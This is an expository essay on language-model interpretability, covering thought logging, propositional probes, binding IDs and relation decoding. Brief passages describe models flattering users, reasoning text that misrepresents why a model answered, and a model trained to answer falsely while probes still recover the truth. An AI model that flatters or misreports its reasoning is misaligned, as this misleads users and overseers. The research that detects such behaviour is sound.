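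Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the search for a system's concepts, from propositional interpretability, the search for its attitudes to propositions. He thinks sparse autoencoders mainly provide conceptual interpretability. A few of their units may stand for propositions, such as the proposition that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out a separate unit for every proposition. Some units may not even stand for concepts. Claude's unit for sycophancy is active when Claude flatters people, but a system can flatter people without a concept of flattery.

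### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal for the field. A thought logger would take a full description of a network's computation, plus relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the network's attitudes. In his chess example, the log records that the system has the goal of winning, is 80% confident that moving its queen to f8 will win, has the goal of making that move, and makes it.

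The proposal adapts a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and desires and what his words mean. Nobody has that much information about a person, but researchers do have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, because they can record every weight and activation.

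Reading a model in propositions still requires a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most philosophical theories appeal to information, to use, or to both. If a theory appeals to information, a state that represents cats must correlate with cats under the right conditions, which researchers can test with probes. If it appeals to use, the state must lead to behaviour directed at cats, which they can test with interventions. Chalmers notes that training a probe for a proposition requires examples where researchers already know whether the proposition is true. These are easy to get for a board game but hard to get for most other subjects. It is also unclear how to extend the method to goals.

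No log of a system's beliefs could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and so has infinitely many beliefs. One solution is to log only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, and leave out dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights.

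Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers doubts that this text can serve as a ready-made log, because it often misrepresents why the model gave its answer and probably leaves out important steps.

### Maps, thermostats and mixed formats

Chalmers allows the log to include contents that aren't structured like sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings has no subject or predicate, but it can be right or wrong about where things are. He counts the map as a generalised propositional attitude, whose content we can specify as a spatial structure or as a set of possible worlds (all the ways things could be if the map is right). On this broad definition, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

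The broad definition of propositional attitudes lets researchers study a model's goals without settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. But even a thermostat can meet the definition, though nothing in it corresponds to an object or a predicate. A network could therefore have propositional attitudes in this sense and still fail every test for separable, reusable parts.

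A network may also use more than one format. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that transformers carry content both in directions and in the distances between activations, which attention heads measure when they compare tokens. He distinguishes three formats. In a nominal format, the relations between the representations are meaningless, as with some ways of turning text into tokens. In an analogue format, the representations are arranged like the things they represent. A structural format also requires the network to use this arrangement in its computations.

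By Mallory's standard, Llama's circle of months is an analogue arrangement, but the model doesn't seem to use it structurally when it adds six months to August, since it adds numbers instead. His argument also suggests that a thought logger may need different methods for different parts of one network. For example, a sentence might be a good way to record that Greg lives in Italy but a poor way to record the layout of a city.

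### Probing for facts about beakers and chests

Researchers had begun reading propositions from language models before Chalmers named the project. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave the language models BART and T5 instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and transcripts of a text adventure game. A single sentence in such a game can settle several propositions. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes contains(chest, key) true and contains(chest, apple) false, but leaves open whether someone has eaten the apple.

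To test a proposition, Li and colleagues put it into words and ran them through the same model to get a vector. They then gave a probe this vector and the model's activations for the words that mentioned the relevant object. The probe classified the proposition as true, false or unknown.

For about 75% of the beakers, the probe got every proposition right, compared with 63% for a baseline that assumed the contents never changed. In the adventure game, it got 95–97% of objects and pairs of objects right, compared with 82% for the best baseline without a pretrained language model. Scores for whole scenes were much lower, at 8–14% for the beakers and 49–54% for the game, partly because a scene with more parts has more chances for an error. If a scene has seven beakers and the probe has an independent 75% chance of getting each one right, it will get all seven right only about 13% of the time.

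Li and colleagues also found that editing the representations changed the models' text in predictable ways. However, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models by their predictions instead of with probes, and its less favourable results suggested that the models either didn't capture the state of the world or didn't use it. Size alone may not change how models store a scene. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B texts about objects in seven boxes, and probes could not consistently recover the state of all the boxes from the last token's vector, so a thought logger might have to collect the facts from several tokens.

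This work is evidence that activations carry information about whether particular propositions are true, but not that the network represents those propositions as having parts. The researchers supplied each proposition, and the probe only classified it as true or false. A network with an unstructured pattern for "the key is in the chest" could produce the same results.

### Building propositions from names and countries

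In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) combined the outputs of four probes into propositions, instead of using a separate probe for each proposition. They worked with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2, and short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. One probe classifies each token's activation as one of 60 names, or none. The other three do the same for 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods. The method then matches each country, occupation or food it finds to the name whose activation is most strongly bound to it, using a part of the activations that records which tokens belong together. If "Italy" is most strongly bound to "Greg", the output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

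The method can produce 60 × 71 = 4,260 propositions with 131 directions and one test of binding. Feng and colleagues trained the name, country, occupation and food probes only on texts made from a fixed template. They then tested the probes on new template texts, stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked Tulu questions about the texts.

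| Test | All six facts right: probes | All six facts right: questions | Overlap: probes | Overlap: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Story | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The overlap is the number of propositions that the output and the correct list share, divided by the number that appear in either. One wrong country among six facts gives 5/7, or about 0.71, so an average of 0.90 means that most stories had at most one mistake. Replacing the binding information with a random part of the activations lowered the overlap on template texts to 0.33, which is the score for finding every word but giving half of the facts to the wrong person.

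The probes had the largest advantage over Tulu's answers when those answers were wrong. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", Tulu's answers about the template texts were all correct in only 7% of cases, but the probes still recovered all six facts in 98%. Feng and colleagues also trained Tulu to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The overlap fell to zero for its answers, but only from 0.78 to 0.68 for the probes. In a test of gender stereotypes, the probes were also biased, though less than the answers, which suggests that some of the bias affects how Tulu represents the text.

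The results are impressive, but the method is still far from a thought log. It covers two people, fixed lists of words and three predicates, and with three people its measure of binding did not clearly separate the second from the third. It also infers the predicate from the type of word rather than finding it in the activations, which works because a country can only go with LivesIn and a food only with LikesToEat.

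By design, the method turns every country it detects into a claim about where someone lives. It would output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) for both "Greg has never lived in Italy" and "Suppose Greg lived in Italy", as long as it found "Greg" and "Italy". So it can't distinguish a proposition from its negation, or believing from supposing, which are the distinctions Chalmers's argument started from. It does show that Tulu's activations contain enough information to work out which person goes with which country, but the probe's own lookup rule combines the two into a proposition.

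Other researchers have tried to find a direction for truth itself, which might help with negation. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. One early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Later studies did better, and one found two directions, a general one for truth and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. But a probe that seems to detect truth could instead be detecting something that usually goes with it, such as whether experts widely believe the statement.

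Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for a trial without believing it, and the two states can lead to the same behaviour in court. To tell them apart, we would have to change the stakes or the available evidence and see what the lawyer does. Friedman and Duede recommend testing models in the same way across many contexts, as well as looking inside them.

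### Predicates in planning models

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, tested models on tasks already written in logical notation. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to write plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by plane. The plans listed only the starting state, the goal and the actions, so the models had to track the intermediate states themselves. The models solved 97–100% of new problems of the usual size.

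The researchers then trained one linear probe for each statement about the state, such as that block 1 is on block 2. The probes were perfect at detecting whether the robot arm was empty (arm-empty), but poor at detecting whether one block was on another (on x, y). In the delivery problems, the probes scored lowest on whether a given package was at a given location. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models only partly recovered the world of the task.

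The researchers suggest that the probes may have done worse on (on x, y) than on (arm-empty) because they had fewer true examples to learn from. With five blocks there are 20 statements of the form (on x, y), and at most four of them can be true at once, whereas (arm-empty) is true about half the time. The gap may therefore not mean that networks represent relations badly. The comparison is also weak evidence about objects, because (arm-empty) takes no argument, which makes it closer to "it is raining" than to Green(a).

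A model's output may not reflect information that a probe can read from it. Probes predicted almost perfectly whether the next action was legal, even in models trained only on the best plans. Yet those models ranked every legal action above every illegal one in only 9% of block problems and 4% of delivery problems. This may be reasonable, since training on only the best actions doesn't reward a model for giving other legal ones a high probability. But models trained on random legal actions reached none of their goals when the number of blocks rose to between six and ten, although the probes for legality still worked well. Emami and colleagues ran no interventions, so we don't know whether the models' plans depend on the information the probes read.

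### Whether there is one correct log

If a chess program gives away its queen, it may want to win and think the move is good, or want to lose and know the move is bad. Both interpretations fit the move, and either can be extended to later moves by adjusting the beliefs to suit the goal. Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson raised this kind of problem about interpreting people, and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies it to thought logging. If many incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, the log will depend on the interpreter's choices. On this argument, we can solve the problem either by finding stricter constraints or by giving up the idea that a system's attitudes are whatever makes the best sense of it.

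Looking inside the network helps us interpret its answers. When Tulu was told to "answer the opposite", its answers alone didn't rule out that it had misread the text. The probes make it much more likely that it read the text correctly and then answered wrongly. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, while Lewis's could also use everything about Karl's brain.

Internal evidence still leaves some choices open. The activations that lead a probe to output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) might represent a fact about Greg, or only that the text connects the name "Greg" with the word "Italy". In Feng and colleagues' texts, the fact and the connection always occur together. Sentences with "never" or "suppose" would connect the words without asserting the fact, so experiments could reduce this uncertainty. It is much less clear whether they could narrow the choices to a single correct log.

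A log can also leave out differences in mechanism that affect behaviour. Two models might both answer yes when asked whether Paris is in France or Spain. One has stored that Paris is in France and infers the "or" statement from that, while the other has memorised the whole "or" statement. A log of dispositional beliefs would be the same for both. But if researchers edited the first model's stored fact to place Paris in Italy, its answer should change, while the same kind of edit might not change the second model's answer.

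We could try to fix this by logging only the beliefs that a network can activate within a fixed amount of computation. But somebody would have to choose the amount, and it might then be simpler to describe the mechanism. Chalmers can accept much of this. He suggests adding the responsible mechanisms to the log where possible, and he grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict behaviour better. He claims that propositions give people reasons and generalisations they can understand. Llama's arithmetic with months shows why both kinds of description are useful. "Six months after August is February" is a fair report of what the model works out, but it omits the 14 that the model computes on the way.

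None of this shows that networks contain propositions. People want a log made of sentences because they state what they know in sentences, which is a fact about the log's readers rather than the network. Much of human thinking, such as picturing a table or feeling a pain, is awkward to put into sentences. Chalmers replies that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought, and without being built around beliefs and desires. His reply is a good defence of the log as a description of content, but he gives up any claim about how the network encodes that content.

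To show that propositions are units in the network itself, researchers would need to find a process that operates on whole propositions. They might look for an edit that changes the model's attitude to "Greg lives in Italy" from belief to supposition without breaking the link between Greg and Italy, and then check whether the same edit works for "Laura is a nurse".

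## How language models tie a property to the right object

A model can't represent that Greg lives in Italy, whether as a belief or a supposition, unless something in it ties Italy to Greg rather than to another person, such as Laura. If the mechanism that does this works for any object and any property, a list of active features leaves out something the model relies on, which challenges the view that activations hold only a set of features.

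Tying a property to the right object is somewhat easier for a language model because it keeps a separate vector for each word and never has to add them all together. But nothing about Italy as a country links it to Greg, so when a question asks where Greg lives, the model still has to pick the right country out of the text.

### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta. Their texts said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model adds one vector to "Alice" and "France" to mark them as pair 0, and another to "Bob" and "Thailand" to mark them as pair 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose mark matches his. They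 call these marks binding IDs, and "tag" will do as a shorter word. For pair k, the vectors are

name: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the name and f_A(a) represents the country. The tag is b_E(k) for names and b_A(k) for countries. These can be different vectors as long as the model can match them.

If this is right, the vector for "France" contains only the country and the tag. Replacing it with the vector for another country, taken from the same place in a different text, should change Alice's country but not Bob's, and it did. The positions of the words in the text also shouldn't matter. The way LLaMA encodes positions let the researchers swap the apparent positions of Alice's and Bob's vectors, and the answers hardly changed. When they changed the countries' positions instead, the later country became slightly more likely, whichever person the question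 was about.

To swap the tags, Feng and Steinhardt needed the difference between them. They averaged the vectors for the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first. Because the countries vary from text to text, their contributions roughly cancel, which leaves Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0).

Suppose that vectors have four numbers, with the country in the first two and the tag in the last two. (In a real model, both are spread over many numbers.) The vectors might be

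France, pair 0: (3, 1, 1, 0)

Thailand, pair 1: (2, 4, 0, 1)

so that Δ = (0, 0, −1, 1). Adding Δ to France gives (3, 1, 0, 1), and subtracting it from Thailand gives (2, 4, 1, 0). The countries are intact, but they have exchanged tags. Alice still has the tag for pair 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should answer that she lives in Bangkok.

The model did what the formula predicts. The table gives the share of answers that were correct for the original text:

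| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries exchange tags | 0% | 3% |
| Names exchange tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchange tags | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the second edit repaired the effect of the first, which would not happen if the edits merely damaged the model. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

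The tags also work outside the task they came from. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from texts about three people and their countries, and replaced them with tags from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from texts about who likes which fruit, and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes. With random vectors it was 31%, about chance. So the tags that tie "square" to "green" can also tie Alice to France, which is good evidence that the mechanism is reusable. Tags transferred less well from texts in which the property was a whole sentence of biography (47%).

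Networks don't always learn such tags. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on sequences of the form name, property, name, property, name, where the network had to output the property paired with the final name. The words were arbitrary, and the pairings changed with each sequence. After training, swapping the tags switched the answer in 100% of cases, even in a network without attention heads. The figure was 23% when the vocabulary had only five words, and 44% when each word had appeared in training only as a name or only as a property and the test reversed these roles. Varied data seem to matter more than the transformer's design, at least in networks this small.

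The set-of-features view can partly account for the tag by treating it as one more feature, such as "belongs to pair 0". The same tags recur from text to text, and a sparse autoencoder could in principle find them. But the feature is useful only to a model that treats words with matching tags as belonging together, and the list of features doesn't include this rule. The rule does the same job as the Merge operator in Quine's logic without variables.

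The tags also work only because each word has its own vector. If the model added up the four tagged vectors, the total would be the same whether Alice was paired with France or with Thailand. Tensor products could be added together without losing the pairing.

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which a model did not use tags. They gave Tulu-13b, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, two options for classifying film reviews, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then replaced the activations for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it with those from a text in which the letters were swapped. The model almost always switched letters, so it must have stored the letter directly with the option. If the activations had held only the option and a tag, replacing them would have changed nothing, because both were the same in the two texts.

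### Tags that follow the order of mention

With only two pairs, it is hard to tell what distinguishes one tag from another. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used lists of seven pairs. One list starts with Box Z, which holds the coffee, followed by Box M with the stone and Box H with the map. They took the vector for the box's letter in the question and looked for the directions along which such vectors vary most. In layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, the vectors lay along one of these directions in the order in which the list mentioned the boxes.

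Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps and asked the model what was in the box. After one step it answered "stone", and after two, "map". The next four answers were "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", so the answers repeated the map, skipped the coat and otherwise followed the order of the list. The researchers suggest that each place in the order takes up a stretch of the line instead of a point, so a step can fall short of the next stretch or go past it. Over many texts, the model favored each item most after roughly the matching number of steps. The same kind of direction exists in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

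The direction tracks a box's place in the order, not its distance from the start of the text. When the researchers put phrases like "I will find out that" before the list, every box moved to a later token but kept its place in the order. A box's value on the direction was almost uncorrelated with the length of the added phrase.

The direction encodes order even when there is nothing to bind. In some texts, the apple, the bell and the boxes were scattered around, with nothing inside anything else. The order of the objects still correlated strongly with that of the boxes, only slightly less than in the original texts. The model seems to number things as they come up and to use the numbers for binding when a question requires it. This experiment covered only the vectors in the question, so it doesn't show how the model numbers things as it reads.

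Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that a model can look up a tag before it looks up the word that goes with it. They gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They then copied the vector for the last token of the prompt from one story into another. In their example, the correct answer in the story they copied from was tea, the first drink mentioned. The story they copied into had different drinks, and its correct answer was coffee, the second one mentioned.

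After layer 56, the transfer made the model answer "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the receiving story but wrong for both stories. At this stage the vector probably held something like "the first drink", and the model then found the matching drink in the story it was reading. Prakash and colleagues call the copy of this information at the end of the prompt a pointer, and the matching copy at the earlier word an address.

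An attention head can do the matching. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, then takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. If the query contains the pointer and the keys contain the addresses, the head selects the right drink regardless of which drink it is.

### What changes in a long list

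Numbering each pair by its order in the list works well for two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 pairs. They found that order becomes unreliable in the middle of the list, and that models also find the answer in two other ways.

Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with the question what Tim loves. Into this run, the researchers copied the last token's vector from a text in which Joe goes with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and in which the question was about Ann. There are three possible effects:

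- If the vector holds Ann's place in the order, which was second, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the receiving text.
- If it holds the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the receiving text.
- If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. With 20 items, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were items near the one it pointed to, which suggests that the model's information about position was imprecise.

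Which of the other mechanisms the model relies on depends on where the answer is in its clause. For "What does Tim love?", the model can use the word "Tim", since it has already read that word when it computes the vector for "tea". For "Who loves tea?", it can't use "tea" in the same way, because it computed the vector for "Tim" before it reached "tea", so it relies more on the reflexive mechanism. The pointer is not simply the answer itself, because copying a pointer to "cod" into a text that didn't mention cod did not make the model answer "cod". The same transfer did produce that answer when it was made one layer later, after the model had already retrieved the word.

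The researchers combined the three mechanisms in one formula for the score of item i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and it can be wider in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour exactly one item. The weights w_lex and w_ref can also vary with the place in the list.

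For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. A version that picks out one item by position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. Removing position from the full formula lowered the score to about 0.67, so position matters, but a tag that marks one exact position poorly describes what happens in a long list.

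Unrelated text between the items again changed how much the model relied on each mechanism. With about 10,000 tokens of filler in total, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list except the first item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

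*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports the distinction between position and words. It finds separate subspaces for the two in the queries and keys of attention heads and tests them with interventions.

The lexical mechanism is the least like a name. It finds Ann's drink through the word "Ann", so by itself it would not reliably find the right drink if two people in the text were called Ann.

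### From a line to a grid

Most things have more than one property, so a single number per pair isn't enough. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui extended their earlier work to texts like one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They give each city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation:

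| | Comes from (1) | Lives in (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sean (1) | Phoenix: 1, 1 | Perm: 1, 2 |
| Jose (2) | Austin: 2, 1 | Berlin: 2, 2 |

They then tried to predict both numbers from each city's vector in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Two to five directions were enough to predict them almost perfectly, and the cities formed a rough grid along the two main directions. The prediction worked about as well on 13 other patterns of text, including some in which people had different numbers of properties. After the researchers deleted or reordered some of the cities, the fit between texts fell to about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

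To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers moved the vector for a city like Berlin to many points on it. They asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the model has to infer the relation from the example. The score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector was in its own cell, and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. In another test, they moved the example city's vector to the next column, which should make the model answer with a different relation. The score of the original answer fell, and the score of the answer for the new relation rose. Large disturbances along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbances in random directions made little difference.

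Directions learned from one kind of text, such as text about countries, often worked badly on another until the researchers corrected for the shift between the two. In real documents, they could find the grid only when the text resembled their training examples. The columns also carry some meaning beyond a number, because jobs that someone "hates" and jobs that he "dislikes" had similar vectors.

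The grid is the closest of these mechanisms to a logician's list. The vector for Berlin records the person and the predicate it goes with, as LivesIn(jose, berlin) does. But in logic, *berlin* can also be the subject of another sentence, such as Large(berlin). In the grid, Berlin is an entry in Jose's row, and Dai and colleagues do not establish what happens when the text also describes Berlin itself.

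### Whether models keep an object's state up to date

The texts so far describe situations that don't change. If someone puts a watch in Box 1 and takes a jar out of Box 2, a model could update its record of the boxes after every sentence, or compute only what it needs for the answer when it reaches the question.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* uses texts in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, removes them or moves them. It finds that models mostly don't organise this information by box until a question names one. As with Llama 3.1 70B, probes on CodeLlama 13B couldn't reliably predict from the last token where each object was. Their accuracy was under 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%. A third set could predict whether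 the text had mentioned an object at all, so the model has some information about everything in the text. It didn't process the changes one by one in successive layers, but seemed to gather the relevant facts all at once.

A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, since the information could be there in a form the probe can't read. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reach a similar conclusion with interventions. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then someone swaps the contents of R and S. A model that updates its record would now tie R to the sock. Alternatively, it could leave the original tags alone (0 for R and the rabbit, 1 for S and the sock) and apply a correction when asked:

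ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

A question about R then leads from tag 0 to tag 1, and from there to the sock.

Their results for Gemma 2 9B fit the second account. They copied activations between texts at the full stop after the swap, where an updated record should already exist, and at the colon just before the answer. Copying at the full stop had a limited effect, mainly on the box in question, while copying at the colon had a stronger effect for all the boxes. They also found that 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

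Oh and Demberg then edited the tags in the heads that do the matching. Changing the tag in the query switched which pair got the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random edit. Changing the tags in the keys switched it in 31% of cases. When they made both changes at once, the effects mostly cancelled out (12%), as they did with the double swap in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment. The details vary between model families. In two Llama models, changing the query had little effect and the two changes did not clearly cancel out. The main experiments used only a single swap.

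Removing an object creates a different problem. CodeLlama marks the word for the removed object with a sort of "removed" tag, which makes the model less likely to name that object in its answer. Information about which box the object came from is also present, but erasing it had no effect on the model's answers. In most test texts this doesn't matter, because each object appears only once. The researchers therefore wrote texts where it does matter, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out:

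| Text | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Removes one of two pills, which are in different boxes | 56% | 27% |
| Removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the "removed" tag brought the object back in 59–74% of the failures with hats and pills. It helped less with peaches, probably because there the model also has to get the order of the two events right.

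### How a tag compares with a logical name

In Feng and Steinhardt's texts about coloured shapes, a tag works almost like the letter a logician uses to name an object. "Green" and "square" share a tag, just as Green(a) and Square(a) share the letter a. In the texts about boxes, Box R and the rabbit also share a tag, but a logician would give them separate names and write Contains(r, rabbit). The tag marks words that go together, whether they describe one object or state a relation between two.

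Experiments have partly tested whether tags persist as objects change. The boxes and their contents kept their tags through a swap. A logical name would also stay the same, since r refers to the same box whatever is inside it. But a logician would replace Contains(r, rabbit) with Contains(r, sock), while the model keeps the old pairing and has to correct for it when asked. CodeLlama lost track of a peach after it was removed, which shows that a model can fail to follow one object through two events, though Llama 3.1 70B almost always succeeded. None of these experiments followed a tag while an object changed its colour, its place and the words for it, as experiments on human object files have done.

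Feng and Steinhardt tested a change of description by adding a step to their task for LLaMA-65b. They told the model that Elizabeth lives in the capital city of France, then added in the question that the person living in Paris likes tan and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. The model was right about three times in four. Swapping the tags lowered this to about one in four, and swapping them on both the names and the countries restored it. The model therefore used the tags in its reasoning, but the test was only partial because the question still referred to Elizabeth by name.

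Dai and colleagues' 2026 study comes closer. In one of its texts, the CEO lives in Canada, and a later sentence says that the person living in Canada is female. A probe identified the right person (here, the CEO) from the vector for "female" with 95% accuracy, or 94% in texts that went against gender stereotypes. This suggests that the model keeps the same tag when the description changes from "the CEO" to "the person living in Canada". But "Canada" appears in both sentences, so the model may have matched the country without treating the two descriptions as one person. Editing the tag and then asking the model about the CEO would help settle this.

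Language models connect different mentions of the same thing. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, found attention heads that link "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that, in five models, vectors for different mentions of a named entity tend to cluster together, with scores between 0.66 and 0.9 for how well the clusters match the entities. Neither result shows that the mentions share a binding tag, which remains mostly untested.

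In logic, c = d means that two names refer to the same object, and representing this takes more than linking mentions. One test, which none of the studies here tried, would be to introduce a doctor and a neighbour as two people, give each some properties, and only then reveal that they are the same person. If the tags work like names, the model should either merge the doctor and the neighbour or record that they are equal, and an edit to one should affect answers about the other.

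Researchers haven't tested whether tags let a model count identical objects, and there are some discouraging signs. Tags can separate two people with the same name. In some of Feng and Steinhardt's texts, a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan had different hobbies. The model always answered correctly, and after the researchers swapped the tags, it always gave the other Carol's hobby. But the Carols came from different countries, so the model didn't have to distinguish two people who were otherwise identical, as it would with two identical green squares.

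The two pills are a better case, and the models often lost both when the text removed one. Nobody checked whether the pills had separate tags beforehand, so the fault may be in how the models handle removal. Dang and colleagues also found heads that group Mary and her sister so that "them" can refer to both, but a model can form a group without representing how many things are in it. A direct test would give two identical green squares the same tag and ask how many squares there are. Feng and Steinhardt gave two people the same tag, and the model's answers about who went with which country were then no better than guesses, but they didn't ask it how many people there were.

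The tags are more like a device some logicians use than like names. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) describes dynamic semantics, in which a sentence can introduce a discourse referent, a temporary label that later sentences can use. "A guest arrived" introduces one, so "She sat down" can follow it. "She sat down" can't follow "No guest arrived" because there is no guest for "she" to refer to. Binding tags are also temporary, and models seem to assign them in order as the text introduces things. But if models number every noun, as the texts about scattered apples and boxes suggest, "no guest" might get a tag too, and a model would need some other way to represent that the tag stands for nobody.

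## Whether relations and facts are stored as relations

Binding tags link the things in a text to what the text says about them. A model can also name the capital of France when the prompt gives no hint, so it must have learned that fact in training. Chalmers would call this a dispositional belief.

The predicate in the logical formula Capital(france, paris) can be applied to any other pair of names. The formula can be used equally well to answer "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?", and changing it changes whatever follows from it. A network might instead have learned a separate association for each fact, such as one from the words "capital of France" to the word "Paris", and it would answer most everyday questions just as well.

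### From offsets to linear maps

The oldest idea about how vectors could encode a relation is that the relation is a constant offset. Adding the same vector would then take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. To solve "a is to b as c is to what?", researchers calculate b − a + c and pick the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. Accuracy on such analogies dropped sharply on a larger test, and Lee and colleagues conclude that success depends on the vectors, the test and the relation. In Llama 2 7B, for example, researchers found a shared direction for country and capital but none for part and whole. Offsets between whole sentences follow from the tensor product formula, but the formula doesn't explain why some pairs of words have them and others don't.

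Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, but no single offset can turn both of their vectors into the one for "trumpet", because adding the same vector to two different vectors gives two different results. Multiplying by a matrix can give the same result for both. If Davis is (1, 5) and Armstrong is (1, 2), a matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero turns both into (1, 0).

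Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether language models handle relations this way. Their formula for a relation r is

o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

Here s is the model's vector for the subject, such as Miles Davis, partway through the network, and o is the vector from which the model predicts the word after "Miles Davis plays the". The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are the same for every subject. To get W_r, the researchers measured how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and averaged the results over eight examples, rather than training W_r on correct answers. This average underestimates the real changes, so they multiplied it by a constant β, which was 2.25 for their main model, the open model GPT-J.

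The researchers tested 47 relations with over 10,000 facts, including the countries of landmarks, the colours of fruits and the past tenses of verbs. They counted only facts the model already got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the model's own answer for most subjects. Offsets without a matrix did worse. The researchers could also run the formula backwards to find how to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that GPT-J would continue with "guitar". For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the formula predicted the model's answers, so the formula captures something the model uses even where its predictions are inaccurate.

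Linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. None matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Most of the bad failures involved relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

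### Reading a property off the subject

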